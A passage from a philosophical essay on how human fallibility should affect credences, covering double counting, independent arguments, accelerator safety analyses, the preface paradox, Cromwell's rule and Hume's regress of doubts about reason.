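The astronomer who started at 1 − 10⁻⁹ needed to make this correction once. Suppose somebody reminds her a week later that scientists are only human, and she puts 0.995 into the formula as though it came from an unexamined argument. She gets 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.005, or about 0.990, so she has roughly doubled her doubt without learning anything new. This is double counting, because her 1 per cent already covered the possibility that she had made a mistake. She might have separate grounds for thinking that 1 per cent was too low, and whether such doubts about doubts ever come to an end is a further problem. If the supervisor got his 0.9 by checking the clerk's past totals, he never needed to correct it, since tiredness and slips had affected those totals too.

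People also double count when they pool their opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separating a "credence by my lights", based on one's own look at the evidence, from a "credence all things considered", which also allows for what other capable people think. Someone might put the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.6. If she tells a group 0.6 and the others take it as her own reading of the evidence, they will count their disagreement with her twice, because she has already moved towards them. It is better to report 0.8 and let the group do the averaging. Similarly, if an expert lowers her estimate out of humility without saying so, and a committee then lowers every estimate it receives, hers is discounted twice.

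*Advancing Certainty*, a 2010 LessWrong post by komponisto, objects to blanket discounts more generally. Komponisto accepts that our model of the world could be wrong, but says that the model must include the chance of this, and that we need reasons for it as for any other probability. "Well, science has been wrong before" is a poor reason if scientists have since found out what went wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at between 20 and 40 million years, far too low, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet's interior. Physicists who know this won't repeat his mistake, so on komponisto's view it counts for less against them.

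A commenter under Alexander's post replied that today's physicists belong to the class of scientists who knew their predecessors' mistakes and planned not to repeat them, and that this class might well have included Kelvin. This seems to me a good reason to keep some allowance for error, but komponisto is right that the allowance should shrink as methods improve. We can partly work out how large it should be by counting past errors. Ord and colleagues base their rough figure on estimates that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones.

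### What a second argument removes

The most effective way to reduce the remaining doubt is to find another argument that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the astronomer has a second argument of the same quality, with its own 1 per cent chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. If she again falls back on 0.5 when both fail, her remaining doubt is about 0.00005, a hundred times smaller than before. (Two flawed arguments that gave answers at random would agree only half the time, so the fact that hers agree brings the doubt down a little further, to about 0.000025.)

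The word "independent" matters a great deal here. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave something out, or somebody may make a mistake in the calculations. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, the probability that the argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

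The astronomer's 1 per cent chance of error could consist of a 0.1 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, a 0.8 per cent chance that the model is wrong, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake in the calculations. If another team repeats her calculations with the same model and theory, they can remove only the last of these, leaving about 0.9 per cent. A method that uses a different model reduces the chance of error much more, because the two models would have to fail together. But if both methods rely on the same theory, the 0.1 per cent chance that it is wrong remains, however many such methods she adds.

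| Number of methods that agree | Remaining doubt if the methods share nothing | Remaining doubt if they share a theory with a 0.1% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 0.00054 |
| 3 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.000000005 | 0.0005 |

The right-hand column hardly changes after the second method. The astronomer would do better to test the theory itself than to add a fifth method that assumes it. Astronomers use quite different models to interpret the Sun's spectral lines and its oscillations, though both rely on a good deal of the same physics. Physicists can test much of that physics in laboratories, independently of the Sun.

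Repeated checks sometimes share an unnoticed flaw. For more than thirty years, biologists miscounted human chromosomes as 48 instead of 46, an error that Ord and colleagues describe as systematic. If each new count had been independent of the last, the wrong number probably would not have survived for so long.

The safety studies for particle accelerators illustrate both problems. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth. An influential analysis in 1999 put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about thirty steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that limit.

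The analysis did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would be here to notice. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held even though the argument for it had been faulty.

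The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would not create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. First, they argued that several different theories imply that such a black hole would decay at once. Second, if that is wrong, the black hole would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done any damage. Third, if that is wrong too, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The third argument relies heavily on observations of stars, so a mistake about how black holes decay need not affect it.

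### A hundred claims in one book

An author who takes the blame in her preface for any remaining errors seems to be admitting that some of what follows is false. Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) turns this into a puzzle. The author believes every statement in her book because she has checked each one. She also believes that the book contains a mistake, since readers found some in her earlier books. Both attitudes look reasonable, yet her beliefs can't all be true. A universal sceptic might conclude that she isn't justified in believing any of the statements.

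Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 63 per cent, and she should expect one error on average. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) points out that it isn't paradoxical for two claims together to be less probable than either alone, since the probabilities of independent claims multiply. Her 0.37 follows from the 0.99s, so it can't also be a reason for lowering them. If she lowered each credence to 0.98 because the book probably contains an error, she would expect two errors instead of one, and the chance of an error-free book would fall to about 0.13. By the same reasoning, she would then have to lower her credences again.

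She does learn something if a reliable reviewer tells her that the book definitely contains an error but won't say where. If her first claim is false, the book was certain to contain an error. If her first claim is true, the book contains an error only if at least one of the other 99 is false, which has a probability of about 0.63. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.63, and her credence in the first claim falls from 0.99 to about 0.984. A book with 10,000 such claims would almost certainly contain an error whether or not the first claim was true, so the ratio would be 1 to any number of decimal places she might care about. Learning that people make mistakes is like learning that there is an error in an enormous book containing everything people believe.

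Philosophers often discuss this puzzle together with the lottery, but a lottery works differently. If one of 100 tickets has to win and we find out that a particular ticket has lost, the others become slightly more likely to win. When the author confirms one of her claims, her other claims become no less likely to be true, and, as *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) notes, the chance that the book contains an error goes down. The paper uses this difference to discuss a principle called collective defeat, on which, roughly, we should accept none of a group of equally well-supported claims if we know that they can't all be true. The principle implies that we shouldn't believe of any particular lottery ticket that it will lose, which many people find sensible, but it also implies that the author shouldn't believe anything she wrote.

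The claims in a real book are seldom independent. If her claims rest on the same archive, they may all be true or all be false together, and the chance that all 100 are true could be as high as 0.99. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) gives a lower limit that holds whether or not claims are independent: if each of *k* claims has a probability above 1 − ε, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − *k*ε. For ten claims at 0.99, that is at least 0.9. For a hundred the limit is 0, and the 100 lottery tickets are a case where the probability is actually 0. A conclusion drawn from two or three well-supported premises is therefore almost as well supported as they are, but one that needs a hundred may have almost no support.

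In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson later concluded that we can't rely on the rule for combining separately accepted conclusions when those conclusions are uncertain, and that it can be rational to have inconsistent beliefs. The second conclusion is a large concession if believing something means simply accepting it as true. Credences don't require it, because a credence of 0.99 in each claim is consistent with a credence of 0.37 in the whole book.

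### Taking the same amount off everything

Someone who still feels that human fallibility should reduce our confidence might propose that everybody apply the 1 per cent correction to all their beliefs, which means multiplying each credence by 0.99 and adding 0.005. This keeps credences in the same order. The clerk's total goes from 0.9 to 0.896, and the Sun's composition, if we start it at 0.9999, goes to 0.9949, so we still have more reason to trust the astronomers than the clerk.

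Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, named the mistake of overlooking this the "fallacy of gray". LessWrong's *Fallacy of Gray* describes it as the belief that "because nothing is certain, everything is equally uncertain", and gives the example of someone who hears that a lottery ticket has a one in a million chance of winning and answers that there's still a chance. The name comes from a character in a novel who notices that the world isn't black and white and concludes that it is all the same shade of grey. Yudkowsky compares the claim that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium with the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese, which are both uncertain but to very different degrees.

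Not everyone who says "nothing is certain" is committing this fallacy. Often they are only objecting to someone who has claimed certainty, and they may be right. LessWrong's entry counts the grey view as progress over a black-and-white one and recommends putting numbers on things as the next step. A critic can fairly object that for many questions nobody has good numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is about risks from artificial intelligence, answers a similar objection by noting that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that experts have to derive them from qualitative judgements. When we can't avoid a choice, we have to work with such probabilities. Even without numbers, we can often see that one claim is far better supported than another.

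Applying the same correction for fallibility to every belief changes some decisions. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays £1 if the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium and costs £1,000 if it isn't. At a credence of 0.9999, the bet gains about 90p on average. At 0.9949, it loses about £4.10 on average, and a sensible person will turn it down. The correction has hardly changed the clerk's total, but it has multiplied the doubt about the Sun by about fifty. A uniform correction therefore increases doubt by the largest factor for the best-tested beliefs, which should be corrected least. A fair correction would depend on how likely the arguments for each belief are to be flawed, and for claims with several independent arguments behind them that chance is much less than 1 per cent.

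Ord and colleagues consider decisions like the bet but with far higher stakes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from one to about a thousand. If it would only burn down one house, the extra one in a million chance is too small to matter.

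They then apply this to the Large Hadron Collider, where the worst outcome was the death of all 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept, say, at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought in 2008 that nobody had argued for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. A probability that small can only be the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound, because it leaves out the chance that the argument is flawed.

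Komponisto thought that worries of this kind gave too much weight to a particular disaster that nobody had any evidence for. This objection has some force, since the 0.15 per cent is a limit and not an estimate. Someone who thinks that a flawed safety argument makes disaster no more likely than it seemed before anyone raised the idea may put the probability well below that limit. Ord and colleagues consider a related objection, that their reasoning would forbid us even to drop a pencil, since nobody can disprove that it would destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses the same difficulty under its usual name, Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough threatened harm makes even a tiny probability decisive. It doesn't try to solve the general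 problem, because the probabilities that people give for a disaster from artificial intelligence are far from tiny.

The correction also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value. Giving the report's one in a billion a weight of 90 per cent and the corrected one in a million a weight of 10 per cent still yields about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. So a person who seriously doubts the correction may still need to apply most of it.

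### Credences of 0 and 1

If everyone could be wrong about anything, it seems to follow that nobody should have a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Statisticians call a version of this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. There is a practical reason for the rule. A credence of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, and under Bayes's rule, multiplying infinite odds by any ordinary likelihood ratio leaves them infinite. Someone who starts with a credence of 1 in the clerk's total will still have it after a hundred colleagues add the column and get a different answer.

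Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that 0 and 1 shouldn't count as probabilities at all. He prefers to measure confidence by the logarithm of the odds, in decibels, so that each tenfold increase in the odds adds 10 decibels. A credence of 0.5 is then 0 decibels, 0.99 is about 20, and 0.9999 is about 40. The distance between two credences on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other, and no finite amount is enough to reach 1.

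Mathematicians have good reasons not to give up 0 and 1. In standard probability theory, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1, and "it will rain or it won't" has a probability of 1. If we pick a point at random on a line, each point has a probability of 0, yet we will certainly pick one of them, so a probability of 0 needn't mean that something is impossible. Bayes's rule in its usual form also requires us to become certain of the evidence. The supervisor who updates on "my colleague got the same figure" treats that as settled, although he might have misheard her. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for people who are not certain what they have observed.

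Reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for truths of logic and mathematics doesn't work as a compromise, because the clerk's total, if correct, is a truth of mathematics, and nobody should be certain of it. Alexander points out that a theorem with a valid proof can't be false, so all our doubt about it has to come from the chance of a mistake in the proof, and mathematicians have sometimes overturned accepted proofs. The standard theory describes a reasoner who never makes such mistakes. It assigns 4,812 a probability of 1 if that is the correct total and 0 if it isn't, so it can't represent the supervisor's 0.9, which is sensible for someone who hasn't done the sum.

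Who is right about 0 and 1 matters little to the dispute about fallibility. The rule forbids certainty, but a credence of 0.999999999999 satisfies it as well as 0.6 does. An astronomer who is certain of the Sun's composition would have to give up that certainty to obey the rule, but she could otherwise think and act as before.

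## Does doubt about our own judgement repeat until no belief is left?

The astronomer who allowed a 1 per cent chance that her argument was flawed may have estimated that chance badly. If she makes a further allowance for that, she has made another estimate, which may also be bad. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argues that a consistent reasoner would have to go on making such allowances for ever, and that they would leave her with no beliefs.

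The supervisor had no reason to change his odds when somebody merely told him that people make mistakes. Hume's argument is harder to dismiss, because each doubt in his series is meant to be about something the reasoner has not yet allowed for.

### From proof to probability

Hume starts with mathematics, whose rules he considers certain. People often make mistakes in applying those rules, so he thinks anyone who reaches a conclusion should compare how often her reasoning has misled her with how often it hasn't. He thinks of reason as a cause that naturally produces truth, although other causes can interfere with it, as tiredness might with the clerk's reasoning. Once a reasoner has taken her record into account, she can regard even a theorem as only probable, to a degree that depends on that record and on how complicated the question is.

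He thinks that people already behave as if this were true. A mathematician doesn't fully trust a new proof. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. Merchants with long accounts don't rely only on the accountant's skill, but also on the way they lay the accounts out. (Hume is probably thinking of double-entry bookkeeping, in which every sum appears twice and the two sides have to balance.)

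Hume argues that even the shortest sum is only probable. We could shorten a long addition gradually until only two numbers remained, and nobody could say at what length probability turned into knowledge. He thinks the two are too unlike to shade into each other, so he concludes that the shortest sum must be probable too. This isn't very convincing, since a distinction can be real without having a sharp boundary, as with day and night. His remark that the total would be certain if every single addition were certain is more convincing. The clerk had to make fifty-nine additions to add up sixty figures. If he had a 0.999 chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, the chance that he got them all right would be about 0.94. A tiny doubt about each step is therefore enough to produce a noticeable doubt about the total.

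Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid objects in *Of Reasoning* (1785) that a person who knows he is fallible can still be certain that two and two make four, and that a proof is no less a proof because somebody doubts it. But if Hume means only that fallible people should hold their opinions modestly, Reid says, nobody disagrees. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican (2018) accepts the move from proof to probability for the sake of argument and criticises what Hume does next.

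### Doubts about doubts

Hume goes on to treat judgements of probability in the same way. Even the most sensible and experienced person remembers past mistakes and expects to make more, so she should correct her first judgement by a second one about how well she judges. But that second judgement comes from the same fallible mind, and Hume says that reason obliges her to ask how far she can trust it. The clerk's supervisor, for example, would have to consider a series like this:

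1. The total is 4,812.
2. Totals like this one are right nine times out of ten.
3. My estimates of how often totals are right are usually accurate.
4. My opinions about the accuracy of my estimates are usually sound.

Hume thinks that checking our own judgement weakens a belief even if every check comes out in the belief's favour. Each check is itself only probable, so it "must weaken still further our first evidence", and it needs another check in turn, without end. However strong the belief was at first, and however little each new doubt takes away, Hume expects nothing of it to be left.

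Wilson (1983), who is sympathetic to the argument, stresses in *Hume's Sceptical Argument Against Reason* that Hume relies on a real probability of error, not a merely logical possibility. We know that we have sometimes reasoned badly, so there is some probability that we have done so this time, even if we haven't found a mistake. When we lower our confidence to allow for this, there is again some probability that we have reasoned badly in doing so and not lowered it enough. The only evidence Hume needs is a record of past mistakes, the sort of evidence that an employer might use to judge a clerk.

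### Why Hume went on believing

Nobody's beliefs disappear in this way, as Hume recognised. He says that neither he nor anyone else has ever sincerely and constantly thought that everything is uncertain, because nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe and feel. He thinks a person can find no error in the argument and still go on believing as before, and he takes this to show what belief is. If believing were only a matter of reasoning, the argument would have destroyed all our beliefs. Since it hasn't, he concludes that belief is partly a feeling, a livelier way of conceiving an idea, which habit produces and reflection can't remove. He therefore assigns belief more to "the sensitive" than to "the cogitative part of our natures".

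Hume then asks why, on his own theory, the repeated doubts don't gradually wear this feeling away. He answers that we can't keep our minds on them. After the first couple of steps the thinking becomes forced and the ideas become faint, so the later doubts hardly affect us. He compares a tragic poet who makes his heroes witty about their misfortunes. An audience that is busy following the wit won't be moved. (If the doubts did have their full effect, Hume thinks, they would destroy the sceptic's own argument too, but only after destroying every other conviction.)

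Some scholars read the whole passage as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a view by deriving an absurdity from it. Donald Ainslie thinks the target is a picture of the mind as an overseer that decides which of its own ideas to accept. Millican finds this reading plausible but points out that it doesn't excuse a flaw in the argument. The fact that we keep our beliefs counts against the overseer picture only if a perfectly rational overseer would have lost them. So for Hume's argument to work, reason must really require the endless doubts.

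### Multiplying the doubts or adding them

Confidence can be reduced endlessly without approaching zero. If the successive doubts are 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on, the remaining confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × ..., which never falls below 0.89. Reid made a related point when he compared Hume's series of doubts to the puzzle of Achilles, who runs twice as fast as an old man with a start of 1,000 paces. One can divide the chase into infinitely many stages, but Achilles still catches him after 2,000 paces. Robert Fogelin has replied on Hume's behalf that the argument needs only some minimum below which the chance of error never falls. This is a reasonable assumption, since people are unlikely to be better at judging their judgements of themselves than they are at adding.

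Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, find a more basic mistake in the usual version of the argument. (Their title is the philosopher David Stove's verdict on it.) In a companion paper, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, call their main character Maurice. He adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand, gets 500,500, which is correct, and considers these claims:

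- A: the sum is 500,500.
- B: A is at least 75 per cent likely to be true.
- C: B is at least 75 per cent likely to be true.

D says the same about C, and so on. Peirce, Quine and several other readers took Hume to be multiplying probabilities:

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B|C) × P(C|D) × …

If each factor is 0.9, Maurice's credence in his sum is about 0.35 after ten levels and 0.005 after fifty, and it approaches zero as the number of levels grows.

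But anyone who multiplies in this way has ignored the possibility that A is true although B is false. Maurice might have made two mistakes that cancelled out. Or he might be a person who gets such sums right only six times in ten, and this might be one of the six. The rule of total probability, which the astronomer used to allow for a flaw in her argument, includes these cases:

P(A) = P(A|B) P(B) + P(A|¬B) P(¬B)

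Write α for P(A|B) and β for P(A|¬B), and suppose that the same two numbers apply at every level, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Maurice begins by taking B for granted, so his credence in A is 0.9. Then he starts to doubt B but takes C for granted. His credence in B is now 0.9, and his credence in A becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86

Next he doubts C but takes D for granted. C gets 0.9, B gets 0.86, and A gets 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.844. Every further doubt lowers the figure for A, but by less than the one before.

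To find where this leads, let *p*ₙ be his credence in A when the chain has *n* levels above A. Adding a level gives B the credence that A had before, so

*p*ₙ₊₁ = α*p*ₙ + β(1 − *p*ₙ) = β + (α − β)*p*ₙ

Applying this repeatedly gives

*p*ₙ = β[1 + (α − β) + (α − β)² + … + (α − β)ⁿ⁻¹] + (α − β)ⁿ*p*₀

where *p*₀ is the credence he gives to the last claim in the chain, which is 1 in this example. Unless one of α and β is 1 and the other is 0, α − β lies strictly between −1 and 1. Its powers then shrink to zero, so the last term vanishes. The series in the brackets is geometric and approaches 1/(1 − α + β). Maurice's credence in A therefore approaches

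β / (1 − α + β)

With 0.9 and 0.5, that is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6.

The limit is the same whatever credence Maurice gives the last claim in the chain. Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.3. If he gives the last claim a credence of 0.5 because he has no idea whether it is true, his credence in A rises as he adds levels, from 0.55 to 0.575 to 0.588, and approaches 0.3/0.5, or 3/5. If he takes the last claim for granted, his credence in A falls from 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.65 and also approaches 3/5.

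| Levels above A | Multiplying 0.9s | Adding, α = 0.9, β = 0.5, last claim at 1 | Adding, α = 0.8, β = 0.3, last claim at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.844 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.835 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| Limit | 0 | 5/6 | 3/5 |

Multiplying amounts to setting β at 0, which would mean that if Maurice is less reliable than he thinks, his answer is certainly wrong. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also give a shorter argument that doesn't assume that α and β are the same at every level. Maurice's credence in A is a weighted average of P(A|B) and P(A|¬B), so it lies between them whatever his higher-level doubts. If he would still give his sum an even chance of being right after finding B to be false, no further doubts can push his credence below one half.

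In these examples, the influence of the remote levels shrinks to nothing. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the reductions are 0.04, 0.016 and 0.0064, each 0.4 times the last. With ten levels, switching Maurice from certainty that the last claim is true to certainty that it is false would change his credence in A by only about 0.0001. The exceptions are cases where the conditional probabilities approach 1 so fast that each claim almost follows from the next. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suspect that Hume confused the fading influence of the doubts with a fading of the belief itself, which would have been easy to do with the probability theory of his day.

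Millican doubts that Maurice could carry out this calculation, because he would need to know the two conditional probabilities at every level. He also sees no reason why Maurice should want to. Hume's argument still fails, because he claimed that the rules of logic require belief to vanish, and the examples show that a person can doubt at every level and obey the rules of probability without losing the belief.

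### What "nothing" means

If Maurice's credence in A fell to zero, he would be certain that the sum was *not* 500,500. The Hume scholar David Owen (not the Owens who wrote about Descartes) objects to the multiplying reading for this reason, because Hume says we would end up suspending judgement, not becoming certain of the opposite.

Millican removes this difficulty by using a different scale. Hume usually measures the force of evidence by subtracting the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones. If *p* cases are favourable and *n* are not, the result is

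(*p* − *n*) / (*p* + *n*)

On Hume's scale, somebody who was right 19 times out of 20 scores 18/20, or 0.9. Somebody who was right half the time scores 0, and somebody who was always wrong scores −1. So when Hume writes that the original probability shrinks to "nothing", he means 0.5 on the usual scale, the credence of a person with no opinion. The limit of 5/6 becomes 2/3 on his scale, and the limit of 3/5 becomes 1/5, which is still a weak belief.

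The limit can also be exactly 0.5, which happens whenever α and β add up to 1. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, Maurice's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.82 to 0.756 and approaches 0.5, just as Hume said it would. So under the rule of total probability, whether Hume's conclusion follows depends on the values of α and β. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 would suit a yes-or-no message passed along a line of people, each of whom reverses it one time in ten. After enough people, the message is worthless as evidence. Millican thinks Hume may have had something like this in mind, because elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume discusses how testimony about history weakens as it is passed on, and refers the reader to this argument. But for Maurice, a β of 0.1 would mean that if B is false, his answer is 90 per cent likely to be wrong. Learning that he is less reliable than he supposed would hardly justify so low a value.

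Owen and another Hume scholar, Don Garrett, think the arithmetic misses the point because Hume is describing the force or liveliness of a belief, not assigning it a mathematical probability. On their reading, the worry is that reflection will weaken this force until, as Owen puts it in a passage that Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote, "the idea seems in danger of ceasing to be a belief at all". Kevin Meeker disagrees and takes Hume to mean that our beliefs lose their justification. He finds it puzzling that our confidence should weaken if the evidence hasn't.

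The psychological reading fits Hume's view that belief is a lively way of conceiving an idea. It fits less well with his statements that reason *obliges* us to add each new doubt and that the rules of logic require belief to disappear. Millican adds that the argument, read this way, is false as a prediction about people, since few of us feel compelled to pile up such doubts and Hume himself says that our beliefs survive them. It would also be hard to see why the argument troubled Hume so much if he were only describing a tendency that habit overcomes.

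### Does a favourable check weaken a belief?

Hume claims that checking our own reliability lowers our confidence even when the check goes well. Reid thought this contrary to logic and common sense. Suppose a reader has gone over a proof in Euclid several times and found no flaw, then asks whether anything is likely to have misled her and decides that nothing has. Reid compares her first judgement to the testimony of a credible witness, and her second to an inquiry into his character that clears him of every suspicion. Nobody would trust the witness less after such an inquiry. Reid adds that, by Hume's reasoning, we could equally well say that an endless series of favourable checks would make us infallibly certain.

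Wilson's account suggests a reply. When the reader lowered her confidence to allow for mistakes, she may have lowered it too little, but she may also have lowered it too much, as Millican (2024) points out in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume*. If someone estimates that he is 95 per cent reliable, and the true figure is equally likely to be 93 or 97, his credence should still be 95 per cent. An estimate very close to 1, like the astronomer's calculated figure, does tend to be too high, but the reader needed to correct for that only once.

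A few of Hume's defenders, including Owen, have suggested that further doubts make an estimate less precise rather than lower it. On this view a person's 95 per cent becomes "somewhere between 93 and 97", then a wider range, until she can't say how probable her belief is at all. Millican replies that Hume thinks each belief has a definite strength rather than a range, and that nobody has worked out the mathematics of this loss of precision. It also doesn't follow that the range must widen until it covers every probability, just as it didn't follow that the probability must fall to zero.

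Reid also thinks Hume has the order wrong. Hume seems to imagine a man who first takes himself to be infallible, then discovers that he isn't and works out how fallible he is. This man should become less confident. But sensible people already know that they make mistakes, and in which sorts of case they make most, so they allow for this in their first judgement. Reid compares Hume's extra doubt to entering the same item twice in an account. The supervisor would make this mistake if he corrected his 0.9 again.

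### When is a further check worth making?

William Morris, who defends the argument as a *reductio*, thinks we have no more reason to stop after checking our first judgement than at any other point, since nobody can show that the check was infallible. This seems to be the regress's main appeal. Millican replies by following one person through the regress. The person has solved a quadratic equation and concluded that its only positive solution is 16, and he will lose $1,000 if he is wrong.

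At this stage he has no reason to think about his own reliability. If he is worried, he should check the mathematics, for instance by putting 16 back into the equation or sketching the curve. But if somebody offers to insure him against a mistake, he needs to know how likely a mistake is. Suppose he can look up his past work, accurately marked by a teacher, and finds that he got 95 per cent of such equations right. The insurance is then worth 5 per cent of $1,000, or $50. Considering his record has helped him decide, as Hume recommended.

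Hume next wants him to consider how well he assesses his own record. But if he is worried about the 95 per cent, the obvious check is to count the marks again. If he gets 95 again, he can be more confident that he counted correctly. If he gets 97, he should count once more, because at 97 per cent the insurance would be worth only $30. If he gets a different figure every time, he should conclude that he is bad at counting marks. Reflecting in general terms on how good he is at assessing himself doesn't help him in any of these cases.

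Millican describes one unusual case in which it would help. The man has often estimated his reliability before, and reliable feedback has always shown his estimates to be 3 percentage points too high. He should then lower his estimate from 95 to 92 percent and be willing to pay $80. This new information justifies moving to the third level, but it gives him no reason to change his answer to the equation. To move to a fourth level, he would need a record of how well he had corrected his past estimates, which hardly anybody has. Millican admits that he can't think of a realistic example in which it makes sense to go much further, and invites anyone who disagrees to produce one.

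This answers Morris's charge of arbitrariness. The man stops at 95 per cent because he has used all the information that bears on the figure, not because he thinks it is infallible. A defender of Hume might say that he must still have some doubt about the figure, and that to ignore the doubt is to pretend to be certain. But he can take the doubt into account when he responds to new evidence. If his 95 per cent came from 19 correct answers out of 20, one more mistake would lower his record to about 90 per cent. If it came from 1,900 out of 2,000, one more mistake would hardly change it. He should be more willing to revise the first figure than the second, while paying $50 for the insurance in either case.

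Millican also uses Hume's own method to argue against the regress. If we should trust a way of reasoning according to its record, we should ask how well endless self-examination has worked for people who tried it. People who have learned to solve equations with a teacher correcting them are usually much better at that than at judging their own judgement in the abstract. Dwelling on their failings can also make them do worse, as when a chess player worries about his endgames in the middle of one. If Maurice or the man with the equation really followed the regress to its end, he would abandon answers that were right more than nine times out of ten.

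### The argument's disappearance

According to Millican, Hume refers to his doubts about reason several times elsewhere in the *Treatise*, and they lead to the despair at the end of the first book. Hume writes there that only our inability to follow long abstract arguments saves us from total scepticism. Rejecting all such arguments would mean giving up science and philosophy, but accepting them would lead to total scepticism. He can't see what we ought to do, and recovers by having dinner and playing backgammon with his friends.

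The argument does not appear in Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which covers many of the same topics as the *Treatise*. Owen (2015), in *Scepticism with regard to Reason*, notes that it is hard to find any trace of the argument there, and suggests that this may be why many important books on Hume ignore it. Millican thinks Hume had seen that the argument fails. The *Enquiry* is full of examples, with more than twenty in its discussion of induction, where the corresponding section of the *Treatise* has one. If Hume tried to illustrate the endless doubts with examples, he would have had as much trouble as Millican did. In the *Enquiry* he also rejects the demand that we prove our faculties trustworthy before we use them, because a person who accepted it could never be cured of doubt.

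This evidence is only circumstantial. Hume never said that he had changed his mind about the argument, and he told a correspondent that he had been shortening and simplifying, which would explain many of the omissions. Atkinson and Peijnenburg report David Raynor's suggestion that the mathematically minded Richard Price talked him out of it. The *Enquiry* does still give some advice about fallibility. Hume recommends that we start from clear principles, advance cautiously and review our conclusions often, as a colleague does by adding the clerk's column again.

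## Must a universal sceptic doubt his own doubt?

Anyone who argues that fallible people should doubt all their beliefs is a fallible person stating a belief, so it seems that he should doubt that one too. The objection has three steps:

1. Human fallibility is a sufficient reason to doubt any belief that a human being holds.
2. The claim in step 1 is a belief that some human beings hold.
3. So human fallibility is a sufficient reason for them to doubt the claim in step 1.

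The reasoning is valid, but people disagree about what it implies for the sceptical principle in step 1. They may conclude that the principle is false, that nobody can rationally believe it, or that it is idle, meaning that it doesn't support any doubt. These conclusions are independent. For example, the principle might be true but impossible to believe rationally, rather like Moore's sentence about the rain.

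Some claims imply their own falsehood. If nothing is true, then "nothing is true" is not true. Ancient philosophers collected such cases, and Castagnoli, in *«Everything is True», «Everything is False»*, treats them as a single family. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic, credits Democritus and Plato with an argument of this kind against Protagoras, who held that every appearance is true. It appears to some people that not every appearance is true. If Protagoras is right, that appearance is true, and so his view is false.

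The sceptical principle doesn't belong to this family, because it implies only that we have a reason to doubt the principle itself, and we have reasons to doubt many true things. Suppose a card on a noticeboard reads "Don't rely on anything on this noticeboard without checking it elsewhere". A reader who takes the advice should check the card too, but the advice is still good if the noticeboard is full of mistakes.

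### How much confidence does self-doubt restore?

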